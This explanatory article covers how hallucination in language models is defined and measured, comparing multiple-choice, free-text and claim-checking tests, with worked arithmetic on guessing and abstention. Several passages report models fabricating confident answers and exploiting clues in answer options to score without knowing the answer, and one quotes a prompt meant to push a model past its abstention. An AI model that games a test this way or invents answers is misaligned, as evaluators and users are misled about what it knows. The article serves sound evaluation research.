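# Measuring hallucination in language models: multiple-choice tests, free-text answers and claim checking in specialised technical fields

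## What counts as hallucination, and three ways to test for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, using patterns from an enormous body of earlier writing. Much of this text is true, but some is false and reads just like the rest, which is usually called hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know".

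Anyone who wants to use such a model in medicine, law or engineering will ask how often this happens. There is no single figure, because the measured rate depends on how the evaluator defines hallucination and on the form of the test.

### Contradicting a document and getting the world wrong

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of fourteen bibliographic databases in which Maleki and colleagues found no consistent use of the word in AI. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". That definition is fine for everyday use, but a tester also has to know what to check the response against.

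Hallucination was first judged against a supplied text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it happened to be true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word increasingly came to mean a false statement about the world.

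The same sentence can count as a hallucination in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. They propose defining, for every test, the reference sources (such as a document, a database or the real world) and a rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

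Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, draw different distinctions. They call output *intrinsic* hallucination if it is inconsistent with the text supplied to the model, such as a summary stating that US regulators rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reports that they approved it. *Extrinsic* hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, on a point that the supplied text neither supports nor refutes. They treat truth about the world separately, as factuality, and exclude it from the definition of hallucination. For example, a model whose training data ends before the 2024 Games will name an earlier host when asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held. That answer is false, but they don't count it as hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

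This is difficult in practice because outsiders can rarely see the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also define hallucination as lack of support, but they object that a model may have learned a point from another source, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article does not prove disagreement with the training data.

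### Where researchers put the line

Definitions of hallucination differ on counting errors as well as stale facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt itself contains the right answer. Fan and colleagues would class it as faulty reasoning, which they exclude from hallucination along with stale training data and failed searches.

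Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) restrict the word to confident incorrect answers. They group a wrong answer that opens with "I am not sure, but maybe" with "I don't know", because it warns the reader to check. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Much of the published evidence therefore counts confident errors and openly uncertain ones together.

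From here on, *hallucination* means any statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources or in what it learned. This includes misstatements, outdated facts and arithmetic errors, but not open admissions of doubt. *Fabrication* is a narrower term for hallucinations in which the model invents content, such as a value, a court case, a software function or a reference, instead of declining to answer.

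The reason for having both words is that tests mostly see the wide thing, while the narrow thing is what people worry about. Consider a question from AA-Omniscience, a set of short expert-level questions by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*: what is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place? (Coke is coal baked until little but carbon and ash remains. The higher heating value is the total heat it gives off when burned, a Btu is a small unit of heat, and a short ton is 2,000 pounds.) The reference answer is 24.8. A model could miss it in several ways:

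- It recalls 12,400 Btu per pound, which is right, and botches the multiplication by 2,000. This is a slip in calculation.
- It searches the web, lands on the row for anthracite in a table of fuels, and reports 25.1. The search failed, and the model passed on what it found.
- It has nothing to go on and writes 28.0 anyway. This is fabrication.

Outdated facts can also cause wrong answers, but not for coke, because the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Approximate Heat Content of Coal and Coal Coke* (2016) gives 24.800 for every year listed, starting in 1950. In the other cases, the person marking the test sees only the wrong number, not how it came about.

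Kim and colleagues propose a partial way to separate invention from failure of recall. They reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any variant produces the correct answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to recall it the first time, which they call a *semantic illusion*. If every variant produces a confident error, they call it a *confabulation*, which is close to fabrication as defined above. The labels settle after about ten rewordings. More rewordings can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of answers the model cannot recall. Few of the papers they audited ran any such check, so most published rates combine the two kinds of error.

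### Four responses, and what it means to know one's limits

Jackson and colleagues give a sample of each of the four ways a model can respond to the coke question. "24.8" is correct. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but omits the decimal place. A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a reliable table is an *abstention*, meaning that the model declines to answer.

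In a test, a model "knows what it doesn't know" if it abstains, or states lower confidence, on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The abstention rate alone doesn't measure this. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if forced to answer them all, and each abstains on 30. If the first abstains only on questions it would have got wrong, it ends with 60 right and 10 wrong. If the second abstains at random, it loses about 18 right answers and avoids about 12 wrong ones, so it ends with about 42 right and 28 wrong.

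Abstention can greatly change a result. Bang and colleagues tested thirteen 2024-generation models on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined 83% of them and got 48% of the rest wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, declined 14% and got 85% of the rest wrong. Recomputed as shares of all questions, wrong answers come to about 8% for the Llama model and 73% for the Qwen model, while correct answers differ much less, at 9% and 13%. A *hallucination rate* therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is a share of all questions, attempted questions, answers that were not correct, or single claims.

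*Calibration* is how closely the confidence a model attaches to its answers matches how often those answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and even perfect calibration may not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all carry the same confidence.

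### One question in three formats

**With printed options.** A *multiple-choice item* has a fixed set of options, normally one of them correct; the wrong ones are *distractors*. For a question about coke, realistic distractors can come from nearby rows of a US federal table of default fuel values, available as FindLaw's *Table C-1 to Subpart C of Part 98*. The item might read: "What is the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton? (A) 25.09 (B) 24.80 (C) 26.28 (D) 24.93." The correct answer is B, and the distractors are the values for anthracite (A), a mix of coals for industrial coking (C) and bituminous coal (D).

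The test records one letter. If it is B, the model may have known the value, recognised it among the options, ruled out the others, or guessed, with a one-in-four chance of being right. A model that would have written 28.0 without the options cannot do so here, so the test cannot record that fabrication. It cannot record a partly correct answer either. The model can abstain only if the designer allows it, and under ordinary scoring abstaining never scores better than guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a wild guess may be right, while a blank always scores zero.

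In a **short free-text test**, the model has no options to choose from and must produce a value in its own words. A *grader model*, a second language model that marks the answer, compares it with the reference. The test records the answer and one of four grades, so it can now capture invented values and abstentions.

These grades don't show how large an error is or where it came from. Jackson and colleagues require a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, so 24.9 is wrong while 25, which is further off, earns a partial grade. The partial grade may also make the model look better than it is, because the values for coke, bituminous coal and anthracite all round to 25.

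The grade also depends entirely on one reference. That reference is solid here, since the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Default Heat Content for Energy Conversions* (2022) also gives 24.8. But the *Coal glossary* from Union Pacific, a large American railway that hauls coal, puts coke at 13,000 to 14,000 Btu per pound, or 26 to 28 million Btu per short ton. The sample answer marked wrong, 28.0, is the top of that range. If the standard federal value is the truth, 28.0 is a hallucination in the wide sense, but the grade cannot show whether it is a fabrication or a faithful conversion of something in the training data.

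*Claim checking* splits a longer text into single factual claims and tests each against evidence. Most people would come across the heating value of coke in such a text, as part of some advice. For example, a plant manager might ask about switching to coke, and a model might answer that coke comes from bituminous coal, that it is hard and porous, that its heating value is 28.0 million Btu per short ton, and that a plant needing 100,000 million Btu a year should therefore order about 3,570 tons.

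Claim checking comes closest to ordinary use, and it catches false statements that nobody thought to ask about. It also shows the effect of an error. At 24.8 the plant needs about 4,030 tons, so the order is some 460 tons short, but the score doesn't reflect that shortfall. Two of the four claims are false, or only one if the checker accepts the last because the division is correct. Adding three true remarks about blast furnaces would lower the rate from 50% to 29%, though the order would still be 460 tons short. Reiter makes the same complaint about medical summaries in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*. Wrongly recording that a patient vomited is a serious error, and wrongly recording that the patient's wife vomited is much less serious, but a plain count treats them alike.

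Claim checking also misses what a model leaves out. If an answer omits the heating value and tells the manager to ask the supplier, it makes no claim about the value, so there is nothing to check. The omission may reflect good judgement about the model's limits or mere vagueness. And because answers differ in what they cover, two models given the same request are tested on different claims.

### Why specialised fields are hard

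These problems are worse in technical subjects, partly because many of their facts are rarely written about. Kalai and colleagues studied models that have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. They proved that, in a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, like birthdays, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, these models should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. They make few errors on capital cities, which appear many times. Later training can reduce the errors, but models are most prone to them where a field's details appear in only one manual or table. Bang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Wikipedia test. They sorted pages into ten groups by how central they are in the web of links, and on the more obscure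 pages models generally declined to answer more often and also made more errors when they did answer.

Technical answers also have to be exact. The federal values for coke, bituminous coal and anthracite lie within 0.3 of each other, so remembering "about 25" is not enough to tell them apart. Software questions can require even more exact answers. Under the rules of Jackson and colleagues, a model asked which version of the numerical library NumPy first accepted a certain input is marked wrong, with no partial credit, if it answers 1.5 instead of 1.5.0.

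Few people are then able to check the answers. Fan and colleagues gave two postgraduate students ten model answers to research questions, containing just over 120 claims. The students had to understand the underlying papers before they could judge whether each claim had support, and the work took around ten hours.

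## How multiple-choice scores can hide fabrication

A model that would invent an answer in free text has to pick a listed option in a multiple-choice test, and some of those picks will be right. The test counts them as correct, so the score can make fabrication look rarer than it is. The size of this effect depends on how often a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer.

### From prompt to score

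The usual prompt gives the question, then the options labelled A to D, then the word "Answer" for the model to continue from. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) also put a few solved examples before the question to show models the expected form of reply.

The tester then has to extract a letter, and *Look at the Text* (2024) describes two ways to do it. One is to let the model write a reply, then search the text for its choice. *Promptception* (2025) does this search with a pattern-matching program and uses a second language model only when the program finds no letter. The other way needs no written reply. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the tester can take whichever of the four letters has the highest probability.

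The option with the highest first-token probability can differ from the one the model gives in its written answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply beginning "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A although the reply names C. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports mismatch rates above 60%. Some developers keep the probabilities private. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 did not supply them, so only the text of their answers can be scored.

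The choice of method matters for fabrication because the methods treat "I don't know" differently. Ranking the four answer letters always produces an answer, even if the model would have declined in writing. A tester who reads the text can see a refusal but still needs a rule for scoring it. Balepur and colleagues gave any unusable reply 0.25, the expected score of a blind guess. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, left such replies out of the score, which can reward declining because a model that answered only the questions it knew would score 100%, however few they were.

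### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a share g of those guesses right. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = K + (1 − K) × g

Here g is the *guessing rate*. With four options and blind guessing it is 0.25, so a model that knows half the answers scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If it can rule out some distractors, g goes up and so does the score, although the model still knows only half the answers:

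| Distractors ruled out | Guessing rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Unknown but marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test. On the other half, it can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the remaining two, so it gets 25% of all the questions wrong on average. If the same questions were open-ended and the model made up an answer whenever it didn't know one, it would fabricate on 50% of them.

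Rearranging the formula gives K = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), but we can calculate K only if we know g. A score of 75% means K is two-thirds if the model guessed blindly and one-half if it could always rule out two distractors. A model that knows more answers can also score lower. One that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70%, while one that knows 50% and always rules out two distractors on the rest scores 75%.

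This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The model either knows an answer or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- It always gets the questions it knows right, and the answer key is correct.
- The same guessing rate applies to every question it doesn't know.
- It never abstains.

Real models violate all of these assumptions. For example, a model with a false belief may choose the distractor that matches it, which pushes g below 25%. One accuracy figure can't determine both K and g, so the formula is best used to show how far a score could be from what the model knows.

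Blind guessing is the easiest part of the problem to deal with. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing afresh each time has about a one in ten million chance of answering the same five-option question correctly ten times in a row. But repetition only exposes guesses that vary. A model that rules out the same distractors, or favours the same option, can give the same lucky answer all ten times.

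Evidence also suggests that models gain more from seeing answer options than they would from blind guessing. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) took each model's score without options and added the expected benefit of guessing, which for four options means multiplying the score by 0.75 and adding 0.25. Nearly all of the 27 models scored higher than this when they could see the options.

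### Elimination, recognition and clues in the wording

The coke question, where the correct option was 24.80, shows how elimination works. A model that has learned the values for anthracite (25.09) and bituminous coal (24.93), but not for coke, can rule out those two options and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the others. A model that has learned only that the value for coke is "about 25" can rule out 26.28 and has a one-in-three chance. Without the options, neither model could give the value to one decimal place except by luck.

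The options can also help a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. If a question asks for the solution to an equation, the model can put each option into the equation and see which one fits. Raman and colleagues call this "plug-and-chug" and had seen models do it in earlier work on economics questions. A model can also calculate a slightly wrong result and choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model (one that writes out steps before answering) was right with the options and wrong without them.

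Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain the difference between producing an answer and choosing one. To produce an answer, a model has to find a correct response among all the texts it could write, whereas to choose one it only has to tell a correct response from a few wrong ones. The paper includes a question for which DeepSeek V3 chose the right option but gave a wrong answer when the question was presented without the options.

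Recognising the right answer in a list takes some knowledge, but most users rely on the model to produce an answer without being given options. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice. Someone who asks for a drug dose or a legal deadline usually has no list containing the right answer.

The wording of the options can give the answer away to a model with even less knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options for a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the car engine because the others belonged in a kitchen, and this was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass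 bottle, which was wrong.

### Tests with the question hidden

Hiding the question is the standard way to measure how much the options reveal. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger did this in 2024 with four models, including Llama 2, on three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Memorised test questions did not seem to be the reason, because the models did little better than the baseline when they saw the question with the options left blank.

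Chandak and colleagues later trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find right answers from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version where chance is only 10%. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, many of them distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options make blind guessing less useful, but they seem to have added new clues. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit both tests and judged 17% of MMLU-Pro questions to have implausible distractors, against 7% for MMLU. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes auditing medical image questions with a similar trained model that is given neither the image nor the question.

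Training shows what clues exist, but a model taking the test normally may not use them. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Raman and colleagues, who only prompted their models, generally found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU after adjusting for the number of options. But reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited the easier MMLU.

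A model can also score well with the question hidden without cheating. In the 2025 study, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 explanations that three models gave for their choices on ARC. The models sometimes used superficial clues, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question and answered correctly, its guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a shortcut only if the model is right and has failed to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of answers counted as shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Accuracy with the question hidden is a poor estimate of g because it includes many questions that the model could have answered properly.

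In the newest test, Ovcharov used 11,990 questions from the official exam for Ukrainian appellate judges. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options include the correct answer, "perform minor everyday transactions", and "perform various everyday transactions", which is not the law's wording. Someone who knows the civil code might recognise the real provision without seeing the question.

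Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options for each question in eight random orders, without the question itself. Haiku chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku got right in at least five orders, leaving 8,128. Haiku's score on those fell to 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, still got 51.5% right without seeing the questions.

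A model can get part of such a score by favouring certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so it would have scored about the same by always answering A. Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's letter preferences alone would produce and subtracted it from the model's actual score. This left GPT-5.6 with 26.5 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0, GPT-5.4 with 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 8.1. No other model that was not used in the filtering kept more than 3.1 points.

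The exam had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have seen it in training. To check for this, Ovcharov hid one wrong answer option and asked models to reproduce it word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But with the question hidden, neither scored higher on the items it seemed to remember than on the rest, so memory is an unlikely explanation. A strong model trained before July 2024 would have been a better check, but none was available.

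With the question visible, GPT-5.6 got 95.8% right on a sample of the filtered items. The formula puts K at about 94% if the model guesses blindly, and at about 91% if the guessing rate is instead 51.5%, its success rate with the question hidden. The difference is small because a score this high leaves few questions to guess on. Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.0%, and using its hidden-question rate of 32.0% lowers K from about 65% to 62%. These figures are rough because the hidden-question rates cover all questions, including those the model knows, while the formula needs the guessing rate on the ones it doesn't know.

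Rewriting the options did not solve the problem. When Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers from other questions, Sonnet 4.6's score with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is so far below chance that its choices still carry information, now about which options are wrong. Options that mean nothing without the question did work. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden.

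### Pooling the options of several questions

Hiding the question measures clues in the options, but it reveals little about how a model eliminates options when it can also read the question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests elimination more directly with answer pooling. This method merges the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one shuffled list. The model must then match each question with its answer, using each option only once. The method requires no new questions or changes to the answer key.

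On QuALITY, a test about long passages, five questions with four options each were pooled into a single list of 20 options. Under ordinary multiple choice, the chance of guessing all five right is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. With N questions and M pooled options, the chance is (M − N)!/M!. For five questions and 20 options, that is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million. Pooling also lowers the chance of guessing a single question right from one in four to one in 20.

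When a model chooses from a larger pool that includes options written for neighbouring questions, the right answer is still available, so a model that recognises it should keep its score, provided no other option in the pool also answers the question. But a model that previously chose the right answer only as the least implausible of four may now choose an option written for a neighbouring question. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the *elimination credit*.

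Eighteen models were tested on eight sets of questions, and under pooling every model lost accuracy on every set it took. On QuALITY, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, an elimination credit of 0.03. The weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, a credit of 0.24. The gap between the two was 25 percentage points under ordinary multiple choice and 46 under pooling.

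A longer list and a more complicated task could also lower scores by themselves. To test this, the researchers kept the length of the list and the instructions but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. All eleven text models then did at least as well on QuALITY as under ordinary multiple choice. Five of them averaged 75.8% with ordinary options, 59.6% with pooled options and 84.2% with unrelated ones. So the models could handle the format, and their scores fell with pooled options because they had more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

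The elimination credit does not measure guessing directly. Between 82% and 97% of a model's choices on QuALITY came from the four options originally written for that question, compared with 20% expected by chance. Models could therefore still eliminate options and guess among those four, so pooled scores probably still include some lucky guesses. Some of the loss may also be unfair, since a check by three models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions as having a second acceptable answer in the pool. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched 52.0% of all groups perfectly, and 56.2% of the groups with no flagged question.

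Pooling changes the order of the models less than it changes their scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.87 to 0.97 on the main text tests and 0.65 to 0.82 on images and video. But models with similar scores can switch places. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemma 3 12B with ordinary options (76.6% to 73.1%) but lower with pooled ones (56.2% to 58.3%). So multiple choice is a fair guide to which of two text models is better if their scores are far apart, but a much weaker guide to how many of the answers either model has learned.

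### When the right answer is missing

An ordinary multiple-choice question always has a correct option, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise when it has no good answer. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct option from two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told models to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. Seven of the eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the questions with no correct option, and the eighth, Gemma 4 26B, did so for 68%.

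For comparison, the researchers turned the same questions back into separate multiple-choice items and included "None of these answers is correct" as one of the four options. The table shows results for six of the eleven models. A false answer means choosing an option other than "none" when the correct answer is missing, and a false abstention means choosing "none" when the correct answer is listed.

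| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, "none" printed | False abstentions, pooled | False abstentions, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68% | 34% | 8% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 46% | 0% | 19% |

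Printing "none" as an option lowered false answers for all eleven models, to between 10% and 56%, but it also raised false abstentions for ten of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models choosing "none" more readily in general. The researchers also ran separate items that allowed "none" only in the instructions. On these, Qwen3-8B still gave false answers to 97.5% of the questions with missing answers, so for this model most of the change came from seeing "none" among the options.

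Accuracy was a poor guide to how often a model gave false answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost equal accuracy on the pooled questions that still had answers, at 75.0% and 75.3%, but they gave false answers at rates of 28% and 70%. False answers were also more common in specialised material. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them to 38% of the altered questions on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 54% of those in a set of medical image questions. Nine other models gave false answers to between 96% and 100% of the medical questions.

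A false answer here is a hallucination in the broad sense, but the model selected it from the listed options instead of inventing it. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning or set it as low as possible. Reasoning may help, but it does not prevent all such errors. In a similar test by Raman and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 could reason before answering and had "none" as a listed option. When the right answer was missing, it chose "none" for 58% of the questions.

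### Why testers still use the format

Once the tester has a letter, marking is exact because it only requires comparing the letter with the key. No grader model has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. Anyone can repeat the marking years later and get the same result, whereas a commercial grader model may have been withdrawn. All models also face the same alternatives, which makes it easier to study a particular confusion, such as choosing the value for anthracite when the question is about coke.

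Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice with answer matching, in which a second model checks a free-text answer against a reference, and found that matching cost no more across 17 models. Models wrote longer replies when given options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one, and the cost of the extra text offset the savings on marking.

Chandak and colleagues prefer answer matching but still consider multiple choice a useful safeguard. A model might get undeserved credit from a grader model by replying vaguely or listing several answers, which it can't do when it must answer with a single letter. They suggest reporting both scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on answer matching.

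## How multiple-choice scores can exaggerate fabrication

A multiple-choice test can hide gaps in a model's knowledge when the model guesses correctly, but it can also exaggerate fabrication when the model guesses wrong. Suppose a model asked for the heating value of coke would normally reply that it isn't certain without checking a table. If the test accepts only A, B, C or D, the model has to pick a letter, and three of the four are wrong. If it picks a wrong one, an evaluator who treats wrong letters as hallucinations will count a false statement that the model would not otherwise have made.

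### Guessing compared with abstaining

In the accuracy formula from the previous section, K is the share of questions the model knows and g is its guessing rate on the rest. It gets the remaining unknown questions wrong, so as a share of all questions

wrong choices = (1 − K) × (1 − g)

Now suppose the model gets the same questions in free text and abstains on a share a of those it doesn't know. If it invents a false answer to all the others, then

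fabricated answers = (1 − K) × (1 − a)

Both expressions contain 1 − K, so the comparison depends only on g and a. Multiple choice overstates fabrication when a is larger than g and understates it when a is smaller. With four options and blind guessing, the two rates are equal when the model abstains on 25% of the questions it doesn't know. The table shows a model that knows half the answers and guesses blindly on the rest.

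| Abstention rate on unknown questions (a) | Wrong choices | Fabricated free-text answers | Error in the multiple-choice figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5 points too low |
| 20% | 37.5% | 40% | 2.5 points too low |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5 points too high |
| 80% | 37.5% | 10% | 27.5 points too high |

Multiple choice can greatly exaggerate how often a cautious model fabricates. At 80% abstention the multiple-choice figure is nearly four times the fabrication rate, and at 95% it would be 15 times. Ruling out distractors reduces the exaggeration because it raises g. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, multiple choice overstates its fabrication only when it abstains on more than half of the questions it doesn't know the answer to.

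Models differ enough in how often they abstain that a multiple-choice test can overstate fabrication for one and understate it for another. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, sorts replies into those that match the entity's description, hallucinations and abstentions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 51% of the questions it didn't get right, and Gemma on about 4%. If both had taken a four-option test with the same knowledge and guessed blindly when they didn't know the answer, each would have chosen a wrong option 45.9% of the time. The test would have shown no difference between them, and its error rate would have been about 16 points above Llama's hallucination rate and 13 points below Gemma's.

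A model's abstention rate can also vary between tests. In the Wikipedia test by Bang and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 91% for Llama-3.1-8B. The wording of the prompt matters too, as the title of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) indicates. After a model chooses "Unknown", one of the paper's follow-up prompts states that "subjective ability limits should be overcome" and instructs the model to pick one of the original options.

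Free text does not guarantee much abstention either. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two multimodal Qwen models on deliberately corrupted inputs. At a level of corruption where the models should have declined to answer, they did so only 8% to 22% of the time in free text. For models like these, a letter-only test is more likely to understate fabrication.

### Where the calculation breaks down

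The biggest weakness is the assumption that K is the same in both formats. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. Some of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses, and some probably comes from answers that models can recognise but can't produce.

If K differs between the two formats, it no longer cancels out. Suppose a model knows 50% of the answers when it sees the options but can produce only 30% without them. Blind guessing still gives 37.5% wrong choices, but the fabrication rate is now 70% × (1 − a). For multiple choice to exaggerate fabrication, the model would have to abstain on more than 46% of the unknown questions, instead of 25%.

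Occasionally, a model answers a question correctly in free text but chooses the wrong option in a multiple-choice test. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared the two formats on questions about long recordings, using five commercial models. The model was right only without options in 6% of cases, compared with 19% where it was right only with them. The multiple-choice score counts that 6% as errors, although the model could have given the right answer.

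The guessing rate, g, can also differ from one divided by the number of options. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the probabilities that 189 models gave to each option on 31,554 questions. They found that wrong choices follow patterns, and that knowing which distractor a model preferred roughly doubled the information an average question gave about the model's ability. Distractors that attract models with partial knowledge lower g and so add wrong choices.

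Finally, a model that is allowed to decline may still answer, as Eltahir and colleagues found when they removed the right answers and permitted "none". So some wrong choices come from the model's tendency to answer, and would remain even if it weren't required to choose.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Even if a model would answer every question in free text, its error rate depends on how the testers picked the questions. The best-known example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tried their first questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write 380 more, which they didn't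 test on it.

This selection lowered GPT-3's score. Its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 on the untested questions and 0.21 overall, which implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones. For GPT-J, which wasn't used in the filtering, the same calculation gives 0.29 on the untested questions and 0.24 on the filtered ones. The filter therefore lowered GPT-3's score most, but even the untested questions were meant to be hard for models. A 60% error rate on such a set doesn't mean that 60% of a model's ordinary answers are false.

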